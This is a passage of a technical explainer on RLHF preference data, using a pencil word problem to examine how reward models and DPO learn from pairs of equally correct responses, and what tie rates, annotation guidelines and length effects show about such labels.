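# Preference comparisons between equally correct responses and what they teach a reward model

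## Preference pairs, reward models and what it means for two responses to be equally correct

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which responses are better. A labeller, who may be a person or another language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means a probability distribution over possible responses. RLHF suits tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

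The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. These labels are relative. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is often not correct in any absolute sense, and that the responses in a comparison may all be right or all be wrong. When both are right, the label must reflect a difference other than correctness, such as length, layout or the solution's approach, and the reward model learns from that difference.

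The example from here on is a small word problem. A teacher buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils and shares the pencils equally among 20 pupils. How many does each pupil get?

- Response A is one line: 5 × 12 = 60, and 60 ÷ 20 = 3, so 3 pencils each.
- Response B does the same sums under two headings, explains each in a sentence, and ends with a check that 20 × 3 = 60.
- Response C looks just like B, but it works out 5 × 12 as 80 and arrives at 4 pencils each.

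### How a pair comes about

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reviews the standard recipe. Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers, then sample two responses per prompt from it and ask labellers which they prefer.

The rating scale determines whether a labeller can record a tie. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so a labeller who finds two responses equally good still has to favour one. Like other work, it then reduced these ratings to a binary signal for training the reward model, so slight and strong preferences for the same response produced the same label.

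In some datasets, the labeller scores each response separately, and the developer pairs the highest-rated one with a randomly drawn lower-rated one, as in UltraFeedback. On Lambert's sample scale, a 5 means "correct, clear, and notably helpful" and a 4 means "correct, clear, and useful", so pairing a 5 with a 4 yields two correct responses. In mathematics, developers can also build pairs automatically by taking a correct answer as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected, which excludes pairs of two correct responses.

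### From labels to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each item a hidden strength $p > 0$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any number, gives the form that reward modelling uses. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$,

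$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has about a 95% chance. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A reward of 4 therefore has no meaning by itself, and no score separates right responses from wrong ones.

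To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number. They then fit it by maximum likelihood, which means minimising, on average over the dataset, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The quantity in brackets is the score gap. At a gap of 0 the loss is 0.69; at a gap of 2 it is 0.13; at −2, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, it is 2.13.

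Suppose a labeller prefers response B to A because B has headings, and prefers B to C because B's arithmetic is sound. Training uses the same loss for both pairs and lowers it by scoring B above the other response. Neither the loss nor its gradient, which determines how much each pair changes the scores, includes the reason for the choice. If the reward model is to treat the two preferences differently, the difference has to come from the rest of the data or from a change to the method.

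Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. RLHF normally maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to that problem, in which the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

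$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

with $\pi_\theta$ the policy under training and $\hat r$ the reward that its probabilities imply. The policy acts as its own implicit reward model: the more it has raised a response's probability relative to the reference, the higher that response's reward. A label that favours B over A thus shifts the policy towards B relative to A directly, with no scoring model in between.

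### Both-correct, mixed and both-wrong pairs

Pairs fall into three kinds, depending on which of their responses are correct. A and B form a both-correct pair. B and C form a mixed pair, since B is right and C is wrong. C and another wrong solution, say one that gives 2 pencils each, form a both-wrong pair. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same sorting in *Decomposing the Delta* to build training sets for mathematical reasoning. They had four sets because they split the mixed pairs by whether the chosen response was right or wrong.

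A mixed pair may not isolate correctness, either. B and C look alike, so a preference for B over C is good evidence that the labeller cared about the arithmetic. But A and C differ in nearly everything visible as well as in the arithmetic, so a reward model can fit a preference for A over C equally well by learning "shorter is better" or "80 is wrong".

Here, presentation means every way in which two correct responses can differ. It has two parts, style and method. Style covers length, layout, tone and wording. Lambert compares a blunt reply with a warm one to someone panicking about a talk, and a plain sentence of sleep advice with a long formatted plan. Method covers the solution strategy and the steps shown. B's headings are part of its style, while its final check is part of its method because it adds a step to the argument. A fourth pupil might reason that one box serves 4 pupils, so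 each gets 12 ÷ 4 = 3. That solution would differ from A in method but match its style almost exactly.

The line between the two is usable in practice, though not sharp. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compared correct proofs of the same competition problems and had to draw the line twice. To count how many different techniques a model uses, they had a language model group proofs by their tools, theorems and overall structure, ignoring minor differences in style, notation and computation. To measure conciseness, they had a model shorten each proof as far as the logic allowed, then divided the original word count by the shortened one. They called two proofs equally concise if their ratios differed by no more than 10%, so that harmless variation in wording would not count. Length remains an awkward case because B's check makes B longer, so any preference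 for the check is also a preference for length.

### Equal correctness, declared ties and equal value

The literature uses the word "tie" for three different things, and papers that seem to disagree about ties are sometimes discussing different objects.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests how they score equally correct answers with a set of 102 prompts called Ties. The set includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. It can still score "red" above "green", as long as that difference is small compared with the gap between right and wrong answers.

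A declared tie occurs when a labeller compares two responses and records that neither wins. Whether labellers can declare a tie depends on the interface, as the eight-point scale shows. The Bradley–Terry formula has no outcome for ties, but extensions such as the one in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) assign them a probability.

Two responses have equal value when the designer judges them equally good by the standard that matters, whatever label they received. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses "tie" in this sense. It divides the features of a response into core features, on which preference ought to depend, and spurious features, which may merely correlate with preference in the training data. A tie is a pair of responses with identical core features and different spurious features, so whether a pair is a tie depends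 on which features the designer counts as core.

The pencil problem shows how equally correct pairs, declared ties and equal-value pairs differ. A and B are equally correct, since both give 3. If the labeller picks B, perhaps because it includes a check, the pair is not a declared tie. If the developer is also building a tutor for ten-year-olds and values clear explanations, B is worth more than A, so the pair is not an equal-value pair either. Training on the label would then teach the reward model something the developer wants it to learn. For a tool that feeds bare numbers into a spreadsheet, the developer might prefer A or have no preference, and A and B would have equal value only if the developer had no preference. Petrov and colleagues similarly note that a short proof can be ideal for an expert but no help to a student.

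A pair can also fit one sense of "equally correct" without fitting another. An annotator can declare a tie between two wrong answers, or can mark one of two equally valuable responses as preferred because the interface forced a choice.

### Where "correct" is well defined

All of this assumes that someone can tell whether a response is correct. This is clearest when there is a verifier, a program or answer key that marks a response right or wrong without judging its presentation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 if the verifier accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise, and lists mathematics, coding, games and simulation as the areas where it is usually used. In coding, the verifier is typically a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected one. Verifiers can also check whether a response follows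 some instructions. Malik and colleagues used verifier functions for constraints like "Answer without the letter u".

Correctness labels are a little less certain for factual claims. For their factuality prompts, the same researchers asked two language models to judge each response independently and kept a label only where both models agreed.

Even an answer key can be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or unphysical. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One question on metal fatigue required assuming a maximum number of load cycles, and its reference answer was based on 10 million, although 1 million is an equally standard choice. If two responses differed only in which of these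 values they used, a verifier with that key would label the pair as mixed, even though a physicist would accept both as correct.

The idea of equal correctness mostly doesn't apply to advice and creative writing. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different models, and asks which is better. He contrasts this with asking who the president of the United States is, which has a right answer. A poem can break a checkable constraint, such as starting each sentence with the letter g, but if both poems obey it, there is nothing left to verify. Similarly, one can check a claim within advice on sleeping better, but there is no answer key for the advice as a whole. Calling two such responses "both correct" means at most that neither contains an error.

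### Right answers with faulty reasoning

A verifier that reads only the final answer will also accept solution D, which reaches the right number through nonsensical reasoning: 20 − 5 = 15, and 15 − 12 = 3, so 3 pencils each. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) catalogues such cases in the output of a small model trained on outcome rewards. Its example of numerical coincidence is cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. In a "miracle step", the derivation goes wrong and then the correct expression appears without justification.

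Estimates of how often this happens vary enormously:

- *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports that outcome-reward training on hard logic problems raised right answers from 46% to 91%, while the share of solutions with sound reasoning, as judged by a GPT model, rose only from 9% to 22%.
- Yeadon and colleagues collected physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 154 with the right answer, 24 contained a false step. Their definition counts any false claim, including one with no effect on the result.
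- On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found mismatches between answer and reasoning to be extremely rare.

The last of these works suggests this is because mathematics has a large solution space, so invalid reasoning seldom reaches the right answer. When the same researchers had models judge preference pairs, where a guess is right half the time, the models often gave correct verdicts with flawed critiques. Chance probably explains much of how often flawed reasoning yields a right answer, but models can also get there without luck. Mang and colleagues had their model answer competition problems without any working, and on each of four benchmarks the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for between 33% and 73% of problems, which they suspect is due to memorisation.

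If only the final answer counts, A and D are a both-correct pair, and the flaw in D counts as a difference of method. A label that favours A over D is then a preference about presentation in the sense used here, and it is plainly useful. Researchers who want to exclude such pairs need a stricter test. Petrov and colleagues required a matching final answer and a complete justification, in which each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. They used a language model for both checks, and its classifications were right for 93.5% of 200 sampled solutions.

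## How often preference datasets contain pairs that are equally correct

The number of pairs in a dataset where both responses are correct depends first on how often the model answers correctly. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, and a developer samples two responses independently. Both are correct with probability $p^2$, exactly one is correct with probability $2p(1-p)$, and both are wrong with probability $(1-p)^2$.

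| Chance that a response is correct | Both-correct pairs | Mixed pairs | Both-wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Mixed pairs are most common at an accuracy of $p = 0.5$. Above that point, more accurate models produce fewer of them, and once accuracy passes two thirds, both-correct pairs outnumber them. A developer who wants 1,000 mixed pairs has to sample about 2,000 pairs at an accuracy of 0.5, about 5,600 at 0.9 and about 50,500 at 0.99. Roughly 4,500 of the 5,600 pairs sampled at 0.9 will be both-correct.

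If a developer keeps the same prompts while the model improves, correctness can explain fewer of the labels. A strong model would almost never get the pencil problem wrong, so nearly every pair sampled for it would be two correct responses, like A and B. Harder prompts bring $p$ back down, which is one reason the share of equally correct pairs depends so much on who chose the prompts and how.

### Uneven difficulty and pairs from two models

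In practice, some prompts are much easier than others, which raises the both-correct share above the table's figures for equally hard prompts. For example, a model that is always right on half of its prompts and right 60% of the time on the other half has an average accuracy of 0.8. Both responses are correct in 100% of pairs on the easy half and 36% on the hard half, or 68% overall. A model with an accuracy of 0.8 on every prompt would give only 64%. The uneven model also produces fewer mixed pairs, 24% compared with 32%.

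In general, the both-correct share is the average of $p^2$ over prompts, which equals the square of the average accuracy plus the variance of $p$ across prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}[p^2] = \bar p^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

In the example this is 0.64 + 0.04. At the extreme, a model that is always right on 80% of prompts and always wrong on the rest gives 80% both-correct pairs and no mixed pairs. The share of both-correct pairs therefore lies between $\bar p^{\,2}$ and $\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the model's average accuracy. That range is 25% to 50% when average accuracy is 0.5, but only 81% to 90% when it is 0.9, so for a strong model the average alone gives a fairly good estimate.

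Many datasets pair responses from two different models. If one model is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and all prompts are equally difficult, both responses are correct in 45% of pairs and only one is correct in 50%. If difficulty varies, the share of pairs with two correct responses can range from 40% to 50%. It can't be lower because the models' error rates add up to 60%, and it can't be higher because the weaker model is right only 50% of the time. Including a weak model is a simple way to keep pairs with only one correct response in the data, but its responses may also look different from the stronger model's, in which case the labels no longer reflect correctness alone.

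### Counting pairs when every response has a correctness label

Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark for reward models, allows a direct count of equally correct pairs. To build it, Frick, Li and colleagues (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024) took questions from five existing benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. For each question they sampled 32 responses from a single model, using four models in all, among them Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. They then used each benchmark's own check to mark every response right or wrong. The resulting dataset has 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses.

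Thirty-two responses to a prompt form 496 different pairs. If $k$ of the responses are correct, $k(k-1)/2$ of the pairs contain two correct responses. That is 120 pairs (24%) when 16 responses are correct and 378 pairs (76%) when 28 are. Averaging this percentage over all prompts gives the share for the whole collection.

However, the answer would not describe the models' ordinary output, because Frick and colleagues filtered the prompts. They dropped every prompt on which a model got all 32 responses right or all 32 wrong. With exceptions for small benchmarks, they also dropped those with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct, so a remaining prompt normally has at most 28 correct responses. This filter removes the prompts that produce the most both-correct pairs. Applied to the uneven model above, it would remove the entire easy half and cut the both-correct share from 68% to about 36%.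 The filter makes sense for their purpose, because a prompt with only correct responses can't be used to test whether a reward model picks out correct ones.

On the coding questions, some models gave almost identical programs every time, so the researchers told them to write comments explaining each part of the code, which made the responses longer and more varied. Two correct programs count as a both-correct pair even if they are identical, but a labeller has something to prefer only if they differ, for example in their comments. The share of both-correct pairs therefore somewhat overstates the problem if many of the pairs are near-duplicates, and prompting for variety can increase the differences in presentation without changing the share.

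### How strongly annotators preferred the winner

Datasets labelled by people rarely include a check like this. The closest evidence is often the strength of the preference, on the assumption that labellers who see two correct answers tend to prefer one only slightly.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, published such a distribution for general chat prompts. Three to five annotators compared each pair and chose whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could also mark both responses as invalid, but they could not declare a tie. The researchers took the three most similar votes for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number, with these outcomes:

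- 22% of the pairs came out at 0, meaning no overall preference.
- 33.3% came out as "slightly better", with the second response winning 18.5% and the first 14.8%.
- The remaining 45% or so came out as "better" or "much better".

Counting all strengths, the second response won 41.6% of the comparisons and the first won 36.5%.

In more than half of these pairs, the annotators saw only a slight difference or disagreed about which response was better. This measures agreement and is only weak evidence about correctness. Annotators could not declare a tie, so a score of 0 typically means that two of them slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. Two equally flawed answers could produce that pattern as easily as two correct ones. The figures also exclude about 10% of the original tasks, which the researchers removed because even the three closest votes were too far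 apart.

The same annotators had also rated each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. When the two ratings were equal, the direct comparison still produced a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. A dataset built from separate ratings would therefore record many more ties than one built from direct comparisons of the same responses. *TODO* (2024) reports that 17.0% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the responses, have identical quality scores. The figure is 12.1% in a binarized subset of the data, which reduces the ratings to one chosen and one rejected response per prompt.

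Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons for the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, using the same six levels of preference. In the general, science and coding subsets, the labels cluster around "better" in each direction, with fewer in the middle. In the multilingual subset, they peak at 0, as they did in the earlier dataset.

The researchers suggest two possible reasons. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators and may have trained them to give stronger judgements. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, since they came from ShareGPT, a collection of early ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Neither reason seems sufficient, because the earlier dataset used the same annotation company and the same source of prompts as the new coding subset, yet only the earlier dataset peaks at 0. The kind of task, the annotators' qualifications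 and the instructions also differed, and any of these could matter. We therefore can't infer from the two shapes that one dataset has more both-correct pairs than the other.

The annotation guidelines also weaken the link between preference strength and correctness. Annotators are supposed to choose "better" rather than "slightly better" when both answers are correct but one is significantly clearer or better formatted. If an annotator thought B's headings and explanations made it much easier to follow than A, the pair would count as a stronger preference even though both answers are correct.

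### Ties in Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote that the first is better, the second is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the public log of about 1.8 million such votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They found that 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", which leaves about 64% with a winner.

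Other published rates look higher. *TODO* gives 29.4% ties for a released set of Chatbot Arena conversations, and Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, report that roughly 30–40% of the comparisons in three arena datasets are draws. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as a draw. Tang and colleagues' analysis has only wins, losses and draws, with no separate category for "both are bad". Adding the ties and "both are bad" votes in the larger log gives 35.7%, in the middle of their range. Anyone using a draw rate to estimate how many pairs contain two correct answers should first separate these votes, since a user who calls both answers bad is unlikely to think that both are right.

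Some evidence links ties to both models succeeding, although users can also declare a tie between two wrong answers. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the two models' overall ratings made almost no difference. The researchers' explanation is that nearly any model can answer a very easy question, and that answers to objective questions often match. This fits the arithmetic above, in which easy prompts supply a disproportionate share of both-correct pairs.

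The effect is modest, however. If 35% of other comparisons end in a draw, a ratio of 1.37 raises the figure to about 48% for the easiest prompts, so around half of those comparisons would still have a winner. Some of those wins must reflect errors, but many were probably choices between two right answers.

"Both are bad" votes are an even poorer guide to correctness, because users' standards changed. Chen and colleagues found that when users repeatedly compared the same two unchanged models, the share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. Meanwhile, the models on the site improved. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to beat an average one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet "both are bad" went from 19.4% to 20.6% of all votes. If users had been marking wrong answers by a fixed standard, that share should have fallen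 sharply.

### Why most datasets cannot answer the question

Most public preference datasets record which response won but not whether either response was correct. A researcher could check the responses if the dataset included their text, but the large Chatbot Arena log contains neither prompts nor answers. Even when the text is available, a verifier can check only part of it. Besides its correctness data, Preference Proxy Evaluations includes 16,038 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, of which 2,564, or 16%, have mathematical prompts. Coding prompts with unit tests would add some. Many of the other prompts have no answer key. In a small hand-labelled sample from *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), 106 of 150 prompts allowed more than one correct answer.

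The HelpSteer2 data is a partial exception. Its annotators rated each response for correctness and helpfulness before comparing the two. A researcher could count the pairs in which both responses received the top correctness score and see how strongly annotators preferred the winner in each. This would probably be the best available estimate for general chat, but it would depend on annotators' opinions and on how the scale defines correctness. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, for example, a response gets the top score only if it contains no errors and leaves out nothing necessary. On such a scale, a response that makes only true statements could still miss the top score, so the count would be conservative.

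### How construction changes the share

The number of both-correct pairs in a dataset can depend more on how the developer pairs responses than on the model's accuracy. If every pair matches a correct response with an incorrect one, the dataset has no both-correct pairs. For one of their tests, Frick and colleagues drew five correct-incorrect pairs from each prompt's 32 responses. The same pool of responses could have supplied thousands of both-correct pairs.

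*TOUMAII* (2026) applies the idea on a much larger scale, with 4.5 million pairs for training models to call software tools. It sorts the rejected responses into those with no usable call, those that call the wrong function, and those that call the right function with the wrong arguments. The smallest model used to generate responses mostly failed to produce a call at all, while larger ones more often got an argument wrong. Pairs from the larger models should isolate correctness better, since the two responses look more alike.

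This guarantee depends on how accurately the test identifies wrong responses. *TOUMAII* counts a response as a failure if its function calls differ from the reference, including in their order. If two calls do not depend on each other, either order might work, and the dataset would then treat a pair as mixed even though both responses are correct. The risk is greater when a developer skips the test and assumes that the model's own answer is worse than a reference answer. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) used a judge model to check pairs of this type and found that the rejected answer was factually correct in about two thirds of them in one question-answering dataset and 85.2% in another.

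Another common recipe starts with a reward model. To train language models for an experiment, Frick and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, took the highest-scoring one as chosen and drew the rejected one from a random position in the ranking. Suppose that 10 of the 16 are correct and that the reward model scores every correct response above every incorrect one. The shares then depend on how the developer draws the pair:

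| How the developer draws the pair | Both-correct | Mixed | Both-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses at random | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Highest-scoring against a random other | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Highest-scoring against lowest-scoring | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With the recipe in the second row, a reward model that is better at recognising correct answers produces more both-correct pairs. The chosen response is correct more often, but the rejected response is drawn at random, so it is no more likely to be wrong. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one avoids this as long as at least one response is wrong. If all 16 are correct, every one of these methods gives a both-correct pair, and pairing the highest with the lowest selects the two responses that differ most in whatever else the reward model scores.

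Later filtering also changes the share of equally correct pairs. Wang and colleagues excluded the 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs with an average of 0 from reward-model training. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) kept 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons after discarding ties. Such filtering probably removes many pairs of correct responses with no clear winner, but it keeps those whose labels consistently favor one style.

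No single percentage would be a reliable estimate for preference data in general. The estimate is firm only when a developer samples pairs at random from one model on checkable prompts, because the model's average accuracy then strictly limits the share of pairs in which both responses are correct. At 90% accuracy, that share is at least 81%. The evidence for general chat is much weaker. In the Chatbot Arena log, only the 17% of votes for "both are bad" count clearly against two correct answers, and users can reject correct answers too. The true share is probably above the 18.7% tie rate, since easy prompts often still produce a winner, but this evidence is indirect. A better estimate would require checking both responses for correctness in a random sample of comparisons, taken before any filtering.

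## What decides the label when both answers are right

Response A solves the pencil problem in one line, and response B is longer, with headings and a check. Both give 3 pencils, so an annotator who has to pick one must choose based on presentation. That choice depends on the annotation instructions, the annotator's taste, and how consistent that taste is.

### What the instructions ask for

Wang and colleagues published the full guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference, so we can work out how annotators should compare A and B. Annotators first rate each response for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. They then compare the two, giving most weight to helpfulness, followed by correctness and then clarity. For clarity, they should generally prefer the response that is easier to understand, adds relevant explanation or has more readable formatting. Length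 and complexity should normally have no direct effect, but either may settle the comparison when everything else is tied.

A difference in presentation can justify any of the three strengths of preference:

- "Slightly better" covers minor differences in clarity and formatting, as well as matters of personal taste.
- "Better" applies when both responses are correct and follow the instructions, but one is significantly clearer or better formatted.
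- "Much better" applies when there are major differences in readability and formatting. Annotators also use it when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake.

A correct answer that is very hard to read can lose by as much as a wrong one, which matters if a developer later uses the preference strengths as training margins.

The guidelines tell annotators to choose the shorter response when they consider two responses tied, so an annotator who sees no real difference between A and B should mark A, the shorter one, as "slightly better". Because the researchers wrote this style preference into the instructions, nearly every label on pairs that annotators consider equal should favour the shorter response.

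Annotators of coding tasks also had to assess whether the code had enough comments to be readable and whether it followed an established coding style. Two programs that pass the same tests can easily differ in both respects.

Annotators also wrote a sentence or two explaining each choice, and the researchers searched these explanations for keywords. Words related to clarity or formatting appeared in 49.5% of explanations, words related to correctness in 49.4%, and words about length or detail in 31.2%. An explanation could count in several categories. For coding tasks, the figure for length or detail was 38.0%, which the researchers attribute to the instruction about comments. The search shows that annotators often had presentation in mind, but not which style they favoured, because it counted "concise" and "verbose" in the same category. It also covered all pairs, including those with a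 wrong answer.

### How far people agree about correct work

HelpSteer3 annotators give one overall verdict, which makes it hard to see which qualities they agree on. Petrov and colleagues asked about separate qualities instead. Their benchmark, ProofRank, has 382 competition problems and is meant to compare two models' solutions only when both are correct and complete. Even so, solutions from Gemini 3.1 Pro were on average 3.5 times as long as the argument required, compared with 1.4 times for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

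To check how consistently people judge such differences, three of the researchers and one outside annotator with olympiad-level experience compared pairs of solutions. For each pair, they judged separately which solution was more verbose, more computationally demanding, more conceptually complex, more insightful and more elegant, and they could declare a tie on any of these. They made 112 judgements per quality. Two of the researchers judged the same pair in 40 cases, and the outside annotator and a researcher did so in another 22. Identical verdicts counted as 100% agreement, opposite verdicts as 0%, and a tie against a preference as 50%.

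| Quality | Agreement among researchers | Agreement with outside annotator | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 57.6% | 59.1% | 58.2% |
| Computational ease | 83.9% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.1% | 81.8% | 80.7% |
| Insightfulness | 87.0% | 81.8% | 85.1% |
| Elegance | 89.0% | 72.7% | 83.0% |

Two people choosing at random would score 50% on this scale, or somewhat more if they often declared ties. Agreement on conciseness was therefore barely better than chance, even though it sounds like the most objective of the five. The annotators explained that solutions were often wordy in different ways. On one number theory problem, the first solution restated the question and gave the same quantity three names, while the second added filler sentences to its steps. Two annotators disagreed about which was more verbose but agreed about which was more elegant.

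A rule that treats the shorter solution as more concise matched the annotators' verdicts only 42.3% of the time. In one pair, about a die with stickers, the solutions were within 60 words of each other, yet both annotators called the same one more verbose. They also found it more elegant and more insightful.

Annotators mostly declared a tie on a quality when the two responses really were similar in it. Two solutions to a geometry problem made the same calculation, one in 491 words and the other in 987. Both annotators called the longer one more verbose and tied them on the other four qualities. Someone who had to pick the better solution would have had little to go on except wordiness. In the paper's worked examples, between zero and eight of the ten verdicts on a pair were ties, but the researchers chose these examples to illustrate particular patterns, so they don't show how common ties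 are in general.

As a judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b matched the human verdicts 85.3% of the time on cognitive simplicity and 82.1% on computational ease, about as often as a second person did. Those figures fell to 66.1% and 66.7% when it scored each solution separately from 0 to 10 instead of seeing both together. It also picked a winner in at least one case where both annotators had declared a tie. If that is common, datasets labelled by models will contain preferences between solutions that people consider equal.

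### Reversing which answer is longer

Length is the easiest part of presentation to manipulate, and Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) manipulated it in legal work for *JudgmentBench*. They had 51 practising lawyers evaluate model-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. To vary the quality, they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. The lawyers scored answers against an expert-written list of criteria on some tasks and compared them directly on others.

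These tasks have no answer key, so we don't know whether both answers in a pair are correct. But the comparisons do show how people choose when explicit criteria give little help. When the researchers compared answers from different quality levels on one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Some of those ties must be cases where both answers failed the criterion, since two zeros also count as a tie. The direct comparisons allowed no ties, and the lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

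However, the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of these comparisons. To separate the effects of level and length, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge altered versions of 300 of their earlier pairs. The researchers kept the excellent answer and generated a new version of the weaker one, aiming to make it longer than the excellent answer by as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the new version would have about 2,000.

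The excellent answer had won 70.3% of these comparisons before the change. Afterwards it won 43.7%.

The researchers estimated how much of the excellent answer's original advantage came from length by assuming that being longer helps it as much as being shorter hurts it. On that assumption, length explains the whole drop of 26.7 percentage points. The excellent answer lost the 13.3 points it had gained by being longer and another 13.3 by being shorter. It originally stood 20.3 points above an even split, so about 66% of its advantage is associated with length, though the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 44% to 94%.

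The researchers caution that this is not necessarily a bias. A longer legal answer may cover more edge cases, and a model that has to write 2,000 words instead of 1,000 may add useful analysis, so the new version could be better as well as longer. In the original comparisons, however, the higher-level answer won between 64% and 71% of the time whether the length gap was small or large. This fits a habit of choosing the longer answer better than it fits a careful weighing of extra content, although very long answers may also contain more padding.

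The lawyers tended to choose the longer answer, while HelpSteer3 annotators who see a tie should choose the shorter one. The preference for longer or shorter answers may therefore differ between datasets.

### Whether people repeat their own choices

Some labels on correct answers may depend on little more than the annotator's mood that day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. Participants compared two answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history. The model had access to personal information about them for only one of the answers. Participants chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgements (18%). Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

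They favoured the same answer in 68.0% of these repeats. The rate was 58.6% (17 of 29) when the original preference was slight and 73.9% (34 of 46) when it was strong. The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent, so they used only strong ones to test their reward model.

With so few repeats, the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. The researchers also did not check whether the answers were correct. They selected pairs in which the personal information substantially changed the answer, so people might be even less consistent on pairs like A and B, where the choice matters less.

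A repeat rate of 58.6% sounds close to a coin flip, but it is compatible with a fairly clear preference. Suppose someone picks a particular answer with probability $q$ each time they see the pair. Ignoring ties, they make the same choice twice with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

Someone who favours one answer with probability $q$ would repeat their choice 58.6% of the time when $q$ is about 0.71, and 73.9% of the time when $q$ is about 0.85. People could therefore fail to repeat 41% of their slight preferences while still favouring one answer 71% of the time. If the answers they favour tend to share a style, their labels will lean towards that style despite the inconsistency.

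### Where model judges depart from people

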